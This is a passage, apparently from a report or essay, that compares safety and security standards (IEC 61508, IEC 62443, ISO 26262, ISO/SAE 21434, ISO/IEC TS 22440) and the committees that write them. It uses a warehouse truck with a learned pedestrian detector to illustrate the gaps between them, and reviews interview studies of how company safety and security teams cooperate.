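|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 3 of 4, IEC 61508 | A safety function | The function rarely fails, and its developers followed strict rules for hardware, software and tools | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or failure on 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the system needs the function |
| SL 3 of 4, IEC 62443 | A control system or part of one | The system withstands deliberate attack by people with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and specific knowledge of industrial control systems | None |
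| EAL3 of 7, Common Criteria | An IT product | Evaluators studied the design, checked the developer's tests and found that the product resists attackers with "basic" attack potential | None |

The attacker assumed at EAL3 is much weaker than the one assumed at SL 3, and is the same as at EAL2. Moving from EAL2 to EAL3 requires a supplier to test the security functions more completely and protect the development site better, but the evaluators' attacks don't become more demanding until EAL4. A buyer who needs SL 3 for part of the warehouse network should therefore not treat an EAL3 certificate as proof of it.

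Readers can also interpret the same scale differently. Schneider Electric puts cybercrime at SL 2 and hacktivists at SL 3, whereas Wypior, in *IEC62443*, puts both at SL 3. The formal definition mentions neither group, so the difference comes from their judgements of how skilled these attackers are.

The car industry uses two further scales. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. A team sets the ASIL for a hazard according to how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. ISO/SAE 21434 introduced cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which Wooderson describes as a way to scale the rigour of security work. The team assigns each security goal a CAL based on the possible impact and how an attacker could get in, for example through a network. Components inherit the CAL from the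 requirements that apply to them.

A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) indicates how carefully engineers worked, not how hard the product is to attack. The draft specification ISO/SAE PAS 8475 therefore adds a separate rating, targeted attack feasibility, for how difficult an attack should be once the protections are in place. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a supplier to reduce the feasibility of one attack path to "medium". The customer can do this without revealing the design of the rest of the vehicle.

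CALs do not yet have a settled definition. Lightman, who co-chairs the project, reported that the draft had reduced the number of levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. Wooderson expected publication in early 2026 (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, 2025), but the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, still lists a draft edition dated July 2026 (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026).

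ASIL and CAL levels do not match by position either. For ASIL C, ISO 26262 requires a safety assessor from outside the team that did the work, and for ASIL D, one from outside the department. Wooderson shows a proposal that would require the same independence for CAL2 and CAL3 respectively. In this respect, CAL3 would match ASIL D, the fourth ASIL level, rather than ASIL C, the third.

Johnson and Kelly argue against merging such scales because a single combined score would lose too much information about uncertainty. The table supports their argument. If an engineer writes a security requirement on a safety scale, for example by asking for a "SIL 3" signature check, the requirement no longer describes the attacker and instead specifies a failure rate that nobody can verify.

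### How long the evidence lasts

Safety engineers expect their evidence to remain valid while the design and use of a system stay the same, although they do keep checking it. Suppose the truck has a backup relay that cuts power to the motor if the brake controller fails, which happens less than once a year. A fault in the relay stays hidden until a technician tests it. For a single part like this, reliability engineers use the approximation

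probability of failure when needed ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average.

With an invented rate of 2 faults in 10 million hours and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), the result is about 0.0009, which is within the band for SIL 3. If records from the warehouse show that the true rate is twice as high, the result rises to about 0.0018, which meets only SIL 2. Testing the relay every six months brings it back to 0.0009. Lundteigen describes such recalculation as a regular part of operation, and notes that more frequent tests compensate for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable.

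Changing the design requires further work. Lundteigen explains that even changing a setting may require engineers to revise the hazard analysis, and that they must assess software upgrades before installing them.

Security evidence can lose its value even when the system has not changed. Suppose the truck passed a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission, and a researcher later publishes a way to forge the signatures on its updates. The test report still accurately records what the specialists tried, but it no longer supports the claim that nobody without the supplier's key can install a detector. Repeating the same test every six months would not help.

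Security standards allow for this. The Common Criteria treat assurance at the end of an evaluation separately from maintaining that assurance while the product is in use. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide to IEC 62443 from an alliance within the International Society of Automation, says that suppliers must update a product's threat model periodically during its life. Lightman gives a related reason for basing CALs on stable factors, that risk itself can change over time.

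Safety evidence can also expire without a change in the truck, for instance if the warehouse starts a night shift and the camera has to work in poor light. But whoever decides to start the night shift can tell the safety engineer beforehand, whereas someone can publish an attack without warning the supplier.

The different lifetimes cause trouble when the supplier fixes a weakness, because the fix changes the software and the safety engineer has to check whether the existing evidence still applies. Johnson and Kelly, who propose a Safety-Security Assurance Framework to coordinate the two kinds of work, warn that several major security patches can arrive in less time than it takes to redo the analyses. The supplier then has to choose between installing a patch before the safety review is complete and running trucks with a known weakness.

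### How six companies manage security evidence

*Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies handle such evidence in practice. The researchers interviewed 12 practitioners at six European companies, ranging from small firms to large vehicle manufacturers. Four of the companies were in the car industry and two in medical technology. The researchers held seven two-hour sessions with one to three people each, let the participants correct the transcripts, and sorted the statements into themes.

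The companies produced a lot of potential evidence, including risk analyses, penetration test reports, code reviews, training records and background checks on staff. But they often handled it like any other development document, without recognising it as evidence. Teams managed it in their own ways, and the researchers found no organisation-wide framework. Two companies used test coverage to judge quality, but confidence in the evidence depended heavily on who had produced it.

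Two companies kept the evidence in central tools, one of which had originally been used for functional safety. The other four stored it by project, product or team, which makes it harder to collect everything about one vehicle function. A participant from a truck manufacturer objected to central storage because a collection of proof that a system is secure would attract attackers. The same company was also concerned that vehicles stay in use for 15 to 20 years, and evidence from the design stage may reveal little about their security by the end of that time.

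Mohamad and colleagues concluded that the main difficulties were organisational rather than technical. Companies struggled to find people with security skills. They also struggled to decide how much evidence was enough, because standards and regulations did not specify a level of security to reach. The researchers describe security evidence as "more dynamic" than safety evidence. They infer this from attackers' behaviour and from standards that require continuous risk assessment, but did not measure how often either kind of evidence changed.

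The researchers found the six companies through their own contacts, and many others they approached replied that nobody there was working on the subject yet. The six were therefore probably ahead of most companies at the time. Half of the 12 participants had no more than five years of experience in security. The study is good evidence that these problems occur, but its sample is too small to show how common they are.

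PAS 8475 would help address one of the complaints by guiding a company on how much security work a component needs. The project began in November 2022, before the study appeared, but it is still a draft, which limits its use. It would not settle who owns the evidence or where to keep it. The study is a poor guide to how AI is now used to manage evidence, because most of the interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT.

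### What tests can show about the learned detector

Much of the process evidence behind a SIL is unavailable for the truck's detector. Lundteigen states that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI, and that a learned component has trouble meeting some of the standard's expectations. The training data specifies the detector's behaviour only implicitly, reviewers cannot check the detector the way they check code, and its behaviour is hard to predict. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 document on AI and functional safety, identifies some possible approaches, which committees are developing into a further standard. For now, a safety case for the detector has to rely more on tests.

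Suppose the supplier tests the detector on 30,000 separate encounters with pedestrians and it misses nobody. If the true probability of a miss is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3 / 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The supplier can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, provided that future encounters resemble those in the test.

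That condition is easy to break. If only 60 of the 30,000 people were crouching, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 20 for crouching people. If the detector misses 1 in 25 of them, and the truck moves to a warehouse where 1 person in 20 crouches to reach low shelves, the detector will miss about 1 person in 500 there, even if it never misses anyone standing. This is twenty times the limit the test seemed to establish.

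Testing also takes too long to demonstrate the lowest failure rates. By the same reasoning, showing a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 40 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 150 years to accumulate those hours. The supplier replaces the detector every few months, and each new version changes the design. Unless the supplier can show that results from the old version still apply, the safety evidence expires at least as often as the security evidence.

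Security evidence can support a different claim, that the detector on the truck is the one the supplier released. A thorough evaluation of the signature check makes this claim credible, but it does not show whether a contractor tampered with the labels before training.

Specialists can also attack the detector directly, for example by searching for a pattern that hides anyone who wears it on a jacket. If they find none, the supplier learns that these specialists failed with the methods and time they had. The safety test's limit of 1 in 10,000 does not apply to such an attack, for the same reason that the one-in-a-million figure for ignored stop commands did not.

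## Why do separate committees write the standards, and what falls between them?

No single standard covers the warehouse truck's brakes, passwords and learned detector. Several committees write the relevant documents, and each document has a scope clause that states what the document covers and what it leaves to others.

ISO and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, organise this work in much the same way. A technical committee (TC) covers a subject, its subcommittees (SCs) cover parts of it, and working groups (WGs) of experts write the drafts. Countries comment and vote through national committees. A joint technical committee (JTC) belongs to two organisations, such as ISO and IEC, or the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

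| Area | Safety | Security | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial automation | IEC SC 65A: IEC 61508 | IEC TC 65/WG 10 with ISA99: IEC 62443 | IEC SC 65A with ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| Road vehicles | Functional safety group of ISO/TC 22/SC 32: ISO 26262 | ISO/TC 22/SC 32/WG 11 with SAE: ISO/SAE 21434 | ISO/TC 22/SC 32/WG 14: ISO/PAS 8800 |
| EU AI Act | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21: prEN 18228 on risk management | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21/WG 5: prEN 18282 on cybersecurity | Both drafts concern AI |

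The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

### How the split came about

In March 2026, TC 65, the IEC committee for industrial automation, had four subcommittees and 69 groups, according to its secretary (Belliardi, 2026, *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*). One subcommittee, SC 65A, is responsible for functional safety across IEC. Its two main teams for IEC 61508 have 129 and 122 experts. WG 10, which writes IEC 62443, has 185 experts and reports directly to TC 65 rather than to SC 65A. It develops most of its documents with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA).

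The two groups have different origins. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group that supports the use of IEC 61508, describes SC 65A's field as the general aspects of industrial control systems, including functional safety, methods of assessment, and operating conditions such as electromagnetic interference. People who know how equipment fails under such conditions are well placed to write IEC 61508. Slides by Mitsubishi Electric show that IEC 62443 grew out of an American standard, ANSI/ISA 99. Writing it required knowledge of networks and intruders. When IEC published the part with the basic vocabulary in 2009, IEC 61508 already had an established committee and was a year from its second edition.

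In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) argues that safety standards treat security poorly because engineers who are not computer scientists know the subject only superficially, and because large companies manoeuvre around questions of responsibility and liability. Ladkin has worked on IEC 61508 for years and convenes one of its project teams, so this is an insider's view. The point about expertise fits the committees' history, but the companies' motives are harder to check because the discussions are confidential.

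In road vehicles, the groups are formally closer, since functional safety, cybersecurity, and safety and AI each have a working group in the same subcommittee, SC 32. WG 14, the group for safety and AI, wrote ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. ISO publishes the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, jointly with SAE, but publishes the functional safety standard, ISO 26262, alone. A car maker with a question about an attack on a learned component could reasonably take it to either WG 11, the cybersecurity group, or WG 14.

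The European split follows the EU AI Act, in which Article 9 covers the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 15 covers cybersecurity. JTC 21, which writes the standards that support the Act, has a project for each. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed both among 35 standards that JTC 21 was still developing in July 2026.

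The cybersecurity project began in November 2024, and WG 5 had a draft ready in June 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the draft's scope as protecting high-risk AI systems against attacks such as tampering with training data, or inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The draft also provides criteria for judging whether a measure achieves a "vulnerability-related goal". One such goal might be to keep false labels out of the truck's training data. Risk management covers whether the remaining chance of an injury is acceptable, so that question belongs to the other standard.

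The same person can work on separate projects. Belliardi reports about 1,250 experts and 2,647 seats in TC 65, including liaison seats, or roughly two seats per expert. Some experts may sit on both a safety group and a security group, but the totals do not show how many, since a second seat could equally be on a group for factory networks.

### A report to bridge the two standards

TC 65 set up another working group, WG 20, to bridge IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. Its convener in 2026 was Koji Demachi, who also chairs the safety subcommittee SC 65A. According to the German catalogue entry for WG 20's report, the German standards bodies assigned it to their committee on IT security in automation. The same document can therefore count as safety work in one organisation and security work in another.

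The introduction to IEC TR 63069 gives the committee's reasons. Companies found it difficult to apply the many sector documents to one manufacturing system, partly because the documents used even "safety" and "security" in different senses, so industry expected a general framework. Members of TC 65 also worried that security incidents could affect safety functions, as more plants acquired wireless connections for operation and maintenance. They wanted to know whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate system".

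Their answer was to have separate teams cooperate. The report defines a safety domain as the work that assigned people do under IEC 61508, together with the results of that work. The security domain is the equivalent for IEC 62443. The report then adds the security environment, an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Inside this environment, the safety team may assume in its analysis that the security measures work.

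The report's first guiding principle is that security measures should protect safety functions from threats, and that engineers should evaluate safety functions "based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". For the truck, the security team would protect the updates, the service port and the fleet server. The safety team would then calculate how often the brakes fail, assuming that no update is false.

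IEC published the report on 20 May 2019 as a Technical Report, which can give guidance but cannot impose requirements. It has chapters on joint work by the two teams over a system's life, trade-offs between safety and security, and incident handling. It also places the safety and security risk assessments within a broader, higher-level one.

### The dispute over the security environment

Ladkin opposed the project from early on. In September 2017, a member of a system safety mailing list described WG 20's aim of bridging the two standards. Ladkin replied that the group would not achieve this if the work continued as it had so far (Ladkin, 2017, *List of standards related to Cyber-security / Safety-Security mix?*).

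Shortly before publication, Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, set out the objections in detail. One is that the definition of a security environment as an "area of consideration" sounds like a place, but a later passage describes it as a collection of countermeasures. The passage then mentions countermeasures that protect its perimeter, which a collection does not have. The "zones" in IEC 62443 do have boundaries, but the report expressly distinguishes the security environment from a zone.

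This confusion could matter in a warehouse. If the security environment is a place, a safety engineer might assume that everything inside the building is protected from attack, but if it is a list of measures, the engineer has to find out what each one protects.

Ladkin's main objection concerns completeness. Ladkin reduces the method to four steps:

1. The security team assesses the risks and chooses measures.
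2. Those measures become the security environment.
3. The safety team analyses risk on the assumption that security is assured.
4. Development continues from the results.

No step requires anyone to check that the assessment in step 1 found all the relevant threats. If the security team overlooks the truck's service port, the measures will not cover it, but in step 3 the safety team will still assume that nobody can tamper with the brakes. Ladkin called this "inappropriately rash".

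One of the report's authors had argued that the security environment consists of all the measures that the security assessment defines. This clarifies the term but does not answer the objection, because the assessment may itself have gaps. The report's higher-level risk assessment might be a better defence, because someone comparing both teams' results could notice that nobody has dealt with the service port.

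Ladkin preferred a definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI's security environment is a list of the assumptions about how people will use a system, the system's assets, the threats it needs protection against, the people or programs that might carry out those threats, and any security policies that apply. A safety engineer who reads such a list can see that the service port is missing and ask about it. A reviewer can also check whether the measures deal with every listed threat, which is a limited test of completeness. The list cannot reveal a threat that nobody thought of, but it makes clear that the protection covers only the threats listed.

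A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the assumption. Let p be the probability that a safety function fails when needed while security holds, q the probability that an intruder has already broken in at that moment, and r the probability that the function fails after a break-in. Then

probability of failure = (1 − q) × p + q × r

If the safety team assumes effective security, q is zero and only p remains. In the earlier example, the truck's backup relay had a p of about 0.0009, within the SIL 3 band. Suppose an intruder could always disable the relay, so that r is 1, and suppose q is 1 in 100. The result is about 0.011, which meets only SIL 1. To stay within SIL 3, q would have to be below roughly 1 in 10,000.

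In this example, the truck's safety depends more on the security measures than on how often a technician tests the relay. But the calculation also helps explain the appeal of WG 20's principle. Like other probabilities of attack, q is hard to estimate, so a safety team that had to include it might get no result at all. If the team leaves q out, it gets a usable figure for the failures it understands, provided it writes down the assumption and somebody else checks it.

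Ladkin accepted that security measures should be effective, but objected to assuming that they are when evaluating safety functions. Ladkin (2020) repeated this argument at a British conference on safety-critical systems in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, calling IEC TR 63069's notion of a security environment "overly-strong" and its security analysis incomplete. The criticism applies most to teams that make this assumption and skip the report's chapters on joint work. Teams that follow those chapters would have a better chance of finding the gap, but the report only recommends following them.

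There was also a dispute over procedure. National committees consider comments on a draft and forward only a selection to IEC, and the working group must respond to each one it receives. Ladkin believed that none of the formal criticisms by Ladkin and others reached WG 20 this way. They did reach individual members, who in Ladkin's account chose to ignore them. This is only Ladkin's side of the dispute, but the procedure does allow a national committee to filter out an objection before the experts have to answer it.

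Another criticism is that the report recommends coordination without adequately showing how to do it. *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams* (2025), a paper about safety teams and the teams that respond to security problems in products, makes this criticism and attributes part of the difficulty to the teams' different priorities, terms and cultures.

IEC later decided to turn the report into a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements. It had circulated a proposal by October 2022, and Ladkin complained that the text had hardly changed. The German project began in April 2025. DIN's *Framework for safety and security* describes the specification as setting "requirements and recommendations" on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 to a system. In May 2026, Belliardi still listed the specification as in progress and called the work "a challenge by itself". WG 20 was doing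 the work in liaison with ISA84, ISA's committee on functional safety. The published summary leaves open whether safety teams can still assume that security works.

### Security in the third edition of IEC 61508

The same question arose when IEC began to revise IEC 61508 itself. The 2010 edition had acknowledged that security can affect functional safety and recommended looking at weaknesses during the hazard analysis, but several national committees asked for more.

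By May 2019, there were two rival proposals. Ladkin's changed two recommendations into requirements, so that engineers would have to consider security weaknesses in the hazard analysis. It also required them to write security requirements for any weaknesses they found and ensure that the system met those requirements. Ladkin regarded this as the minimum, because it left the methods to other standards. The other proposal excluded security analysis from IEC 61508, and from the hazard analysis in particular.

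There are reasons to exclude security from a safety standard. A safety assessor may be unable to judge a signature check, while experts in IEC 62443 already can. Two standards with requirements on the same password could also contradict each other. But exclusion would remove the one point where a safety team has to think about attackers. Ladkin's proposal kept that requirement without asking safety engineers to design the defences.

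IEC planned to circulate a first full draft in March 2020 but did so only around October 2022. Ladkin had reduced work on the revision in December 2019 because of how the teams handled security. Ladkin found that the draft left out security almost completely.

National committees voted on the next draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), between February and May 2025. It requires engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" during the hazard and risk analysis, but sets no other requirements of its own for malevolent action. It does not cover the security policies a safety system may need, or precautions against people who might damage the system. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for these matters, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordination.

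One sentence in that draft went further, calling it "essential" to take protective measures in all relevant phases of the system's life if a security assessment found a reasonably foreseeable risk. Standards normally express requirements with "shall", so the sentence may have had little force, but it did link the two analyses to the later design work.

A catalogue entry for the final text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), omits that sentence from the scope. The entry otherwise follows the opening of the scope clause closely, so the committee has probably removed the sentence, although it may appear elsewhere in the standard. The 2025 draft limited its statement about malevolent action to "this document", meaning Part 1, whereas the newer text applies it to the whole IEC 61508 series. The newer text also replaces "cybersecurity"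 with "security", which suggests that it includes physical intruders.

IEC has not yet published the new edition. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but the catalogue still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027.

The outcome lies between the two proposals. Attackers remain part of the hazard analysis, as Ladkin wanted, but the final scope omits the rest of Ladkin's proposal, that engineers must then write security requirements and make sure the system meets them. If the truck's safety team records that someone could install a false update, it will have met at least part of its duty under IEC 61508. It will have to use IEC 62443 to work out how to protect the truck against such an update.

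The security committee's draft is more demanding on this point. Belliardi quotes the new edition of IEC 62443-1-1, which WG 10 is still developing. According to the draft, an automation system "cannot be deemed to be safe if it is not also secure", and engineers need to address cybersecurity throughout the safety lifecycle. WG 10 is thus recommending that safety engineers take on a wider task than their own standard requires. This recommendation may have little effect on a safety team that works only from IEC 61508.

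### The joint group on functional safety and AI

IEC 61508 also relies on another document to deal with AI. The 2025 draft refers to technology classes, which sort AI software by how well existing safety methods suit it. The draft applies to Class I software without additions. It applies to Class II software only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. The truck's detector could be in Class II if the supplier can find methods that make up for the limits of ordinary code review.

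A joint working group of SC 65A and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI, is writing ISO/IEC TS 22440. Belliardi reports that the group has 64 experts and that Canning and Mariani convene it. Both also lead teams that maintain IEC 61508, so the group is closely connected to functional safety.

The AI group has no comparable connection to security. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as bringing together experts from the AI committee and the functional safety subcommittee, and names no security committee. TC 65 has a separate group of 16 experts for working with JTC 1/SC 27, the committee behind the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Security specialists may still attend the AI group as individuals, but no security committee shares responsibility for the text.

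The scope reflects this. BSI describes the part with worked examples as offering "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. These may remind a safety team to involve security engineers, but they are unlikely to help the team decide whether it can rely on the measures those engineers choose. The assumption that security works is also harder to justify for a detector shaped by contractors' labels.

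Belliardi, speaking personally and not for TC 65, thinks security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than safety standards and further behind. Belliardi adds that security is needed to protect functional safety. If that is right, ISO/IEC TS 22440 could appear well before the security documents it depends on. JTC 21's draft on cybersecurity may fill part of the gap, but it supports a European law and covers only the systems that the law classes as high-risk.

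### What the scope clauses leave undone

The false update that stops the truck from braking is a useful test of these arrangements because almost every document leaves part of the problem to another. IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021), the functional safety standard for machine controls, excludes specific security measures and refers readers to IEC TR 63074, which was written by yet another group, in TC 44, the committee on machinery safety.

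The pattern extends to communication between machines. A safety specification by the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, contains no security requirements of its own. It calls for an "appropriate security environment" and requires a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the final application. Compliance tests for the specification leave out security, on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms already provide it.

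Each of these exclusions is reasonable. The maker of a communication component cannot know whether it will end up in a truck or a bottling plant, so somebody who knows the whole system has to analyse the threats. The standards also leave few obvious gaps. IEC 61508 requires the safety team to consider the false update, and IEC 62443 gives the security team measures against it.

The weak point is the comparison between the safety team's assumptions and the security measures. The team's result holds only if the measures protect everything the team assumed they would, so somebody has to compare the two and do it again whenever either changes. Among the documents that IEC 61508 names for help with security, the one on coordination is IEC TR 63069, which is guidance. A company could probably satisfy the scope of both main standards without ever making the comparison.

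*Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (IEC PAS 63325, 2020) does set requirements for coordinating risk assessment, design and operation in industrial automation and control systems (IACS), so that safety and security measures do not conflict. But the new IEC 61508 scope refers readers to the guidance in IEC TR 63069 instead, so a safety engineer who follows its references may never come across IEC PAS 63325. The coming Technical Specification could fix this if it requires somebody to check the safety team's assumptions and specifies who. Until then, the check depends on how each company organises its safety and security staff.

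## What do interviews show about safety and security teams in companies?

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed staff in the car industry, industrial automation, chemicals and nuclear power about how safety and security specialists work together. In most of the companies they studied, the two groups analyse risk separately, and security work starts later and has less money and influence. The studies are small, and nearly all depend on what people say about their own employers.

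### The same definitions, but separate analyses

Between February and September 2017, Huber and colleagues interviewed eight experts, one from an aircraft electronics company and seven from the car industry. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *System Safety Practice*, report that these interviews revealed "significant deficits" in combining safety and security work, especially in tracing how a security-related change affects safety.

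Most of the eight interviewees were safety managers or led safety teams, and they had 17 years of experience on average. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked about the three main challenges of considering safety and security together, and then about how the company handled requirements, design, risk and evidence.

Two interviewees, G and H, described an integrated approach. G's company has security teams that take part in development from the start, but G would not say how they deal with the safety process. At H's company, the hazard analysis and the threat analysis run in parallel, and the teams compare results at set points, though the company was still working out when those points should be. The other six companies either checked for security problems after designing the system's functions or did not consider security at all.

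None of the eight reported a joint risk analysis. H's company came closest, since its comparison points would let someone check the safety team's assumptions against the security measures. The company introduced this check on its own, even though the main standards don't clearly require it.

Security had a weak position in several of the other companies. Three of them (A, C and E) had no dedicated security staff, so safety managers, system engineers or system architects did security work as part of their jobs. Interviewees A, C and F said they did not have to comply with any security standard and dealt with security only if a customer asked for it and the budget allowed. This last finding is out of date, because ISO/SAE 21434 appeared four years later and gave the car industry its own security standard.

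Company A kept safety and security requirements in the same software tool but rated the security requirements "QM" (quality management), which ISO 26262 uses for risks that need no special safety treatment. If the supplier of the warehouse truck did the same, the requirement to check signatures on updates would be listed with the braking requirements, but marked as one that safety engineers can ignore. An engineer who filtered out QM requirements would miss this one, which stops a false update from disabling the brakes.

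All eight interviewees gave the same, generally accepted definitions of safety and security, including the six who had no integrated approach. This counts against the view that vocabulary is the main obstacle. The challenges they named, as grouped by the researchers, were the complexity of development, the cost, and the lack of experience and standards for combining the two fields, and did not include conflicting definitions.

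However, the finding covers only the words "safety" and "security", and the standards' differences over "risk", "hazard" and "integrity" are more troublesome. A safety manager who knows the textbook definition of security may still misunderstand a security engineer who asks for "high integrity". Most of the interviewees also worked in safety, so their agreement mainly shows that safety managers agree with one another. A better test would be to ask a safety engineer and a security engineer from the same company to rate the same event, then check whether any difference in their ratings comes from the words or from something else.

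The interviews suggest that agreeing on two definitions would be unlikely to bring the teams together, but they don't show how much trouble the other terms cause.

### When each team starts and stops

*Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams* draws on interviews that Tahara and colleagues conducted in January 2025 with people at five large Japanese suppliers of networked industrial products, such as control systems and robots. In many of the companies, safety analysis began in early planning, often using a method that lists how each part could fail and what the effects would be. Security analysis tended to begin just after the company had decided what the product should do.

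An interviewee at one company defended this order, saying "Security cannot be considered unless functional requirements are determined". This is partly right, because nobody can work out how an attacker would get into the truck's fleet server before knowing whether there will be one. But the decision to use a fleet server also creates the attacker's route. A security engineer who joins after that decision can protect the server, but will find it hard to argue for a truck that works without one.

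Two interviewees in Huber and colleagues' study said that resolving a conflict between safety and security late in development may mean changing the system's architecture, often at a cost the company cannot justify. Addressing conflicts earlier would not prevent every late change, because some of the necessary knowledge becomes available only later or belongs to another company in the supply chain.

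Some safety specialists have the same complaint about timing. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018), an earlier version of the paper mentioned above, reports an online survey of 124 safety practitioners in summer 2017. One respondent wrote that safety staff are "the last to get the inputs", and another that safety costs more when specialists cannot start at the requirements stage. Designers may therefore bring in both kinds of specialist too late. If so, doing the threat analysis as early as the hazard analysis would help less than it seems to, because both would still be late.

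Interviewee A in the car industry study said that safety work on a vehicle ends when production starts, while security work continues until the vehicle leaves service. An interviewee in Japan said that changing the safety side of a product after shipment means paying to repeat the certification tests. A security engineer who finds a weakness in trucks already in use may therefore need help from a safety team that has moved on to another project.

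One Austrian company has found a partial way around this. *Safety und Security* (Hollerer, Kastner and Sauter, 2021) reports a 70-question online survey of six companies that make, integrate or operate industrial automation. The Austrian company has only the safety-related core of a component certified, and regularly updates the external interfaces around it. Messages between the interfaces and the applications pass through separate servers, which the company can update independently. On the truck, this would let the supplier repair the software for the wireless link without reopening the safety case for the brakes, but it would not help with a weakness in the braking software.

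### Why teams report few conflicts

Some of the Japanese companies said that their safety and security staff rarely clashed over a design. They explained that the teams assess risks separately, so conflicts do not become apparent, and that security staff find it hard to argue once somebody has raised a safety risk. Tahara and colleagues add that the companies still had few security requirements and little security experience. They expect more serious conflicts as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, adds requirements.

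A low number of conflicts is therefore weak evidence of good cooperation. Suppose the truck's safety team wants the brakes to respond to a stop command at once, and the security team wants the controller to take time to check that the command is genuine. Unless the teams compare their requirements, each can report that it works well with the other, and the conflict will come up only when a programmer has to choose between the two requirements or a truck stops too late.

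One of the Japanese suppliers met such a conflict when it wanted to encrypt communication in a product that must never stop, even for a moment. As a compromise, an interviewee suggested at least using hashing, which calculates a short check value from a message so that the receiver can tell whether the message has changed. This keeps some of the protection, but an attacker who can alter the message can usually calculate a matching check value too, unless the calculation includes a secret key. A safety engineer who hears that the team has "kept integrity" might not know to ask whether the hash uses a key.

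Putting safety and security in one department at a chemical site does not guarantee that they are analysed together. *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites* (Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2022) draws on 23 interviews in Finland, Italy and the Netherlands. Seveso sites hold enough dangerous material to fall under a European directive on major accidents. Eleven interviews were with people from the chemical industry and its sites, seven with regulators, three with industry confederations, and two with a security service company.

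The sites had teams for environment, health, safety and security, and systems that recorded safety and security incidents together. But a separate IT unit handled cybersecurity, and in multinational companies this unit was sometimes at a headquarters abroad. So "security" in a team's name may refer mainly to guards and fences, while the people who know how an intruder could reach the valves over the network work elsewhere. Specialists often carried out the security threat analysis and the process-safety analysis independently. IT experts did join discussions about process safety and automation, but Ylönen and colleagues question whether this happened often enough, or for long enough, to deal with risks that involve both safety and security.

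Separate records may also hide conflicts. In earlier work, Gleirscher and Nyokabi examined more than 370 reports on accidents and incidents in aviation, road transport and rail, published between 2000 and 2016. They found no report that listed an IT security problem as a root cause. There may have been no such causes, or investigators may not have looked for them. Engineers who rely on these reports will therefore learn very little about attacks. This is a significant gap because the safety practitioners in the survey ranked such reports among their three most valuable sources of knowledge, along with expert opinion and experience from earlier projects.

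Records of attacks do exist. Ylönen and colleagues use a collection of 82 cybersecurity incidents in the chemical and similar industries over 50 years. At least 15 of these affected the control systems of petrochemical installations. A safety engineer would have to know about the collection and look for it.

The Austrian survey seems to point the other way, because it reports that cybersecurity played a part in 67 per cent of safety incidents, which would make the connection hard for any safety team to miss. However, that figure appears to rest on only three answers. The survey covered six companies, but many of its percentages, such as 89, 78 and 11, are impossible with six answers and match eight, seven and one out of nine. The six companies fill nine roles between them, because one makes, integrates and operates systems and another does two of these, so Hollerer and colleagues appear to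 have counted each company once for every role. If so, the third of respondents who had ever had a safety incident amounts to three answers, and 67 per cent of three is two, both of which could come from the same company.

The same survey offers some evidence of joint analysis. By this count, seven of the nine answers reported a risk analysis that dealt with safety and security, and the others planned one. These could still be two separate analyses, and the methods varied widely. The companies' IT security audits covered only security, but at least one company used an "OT Security HAZOP" to analyse accidents and attacks together. In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow were too high or too low.

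### Standing, money and training

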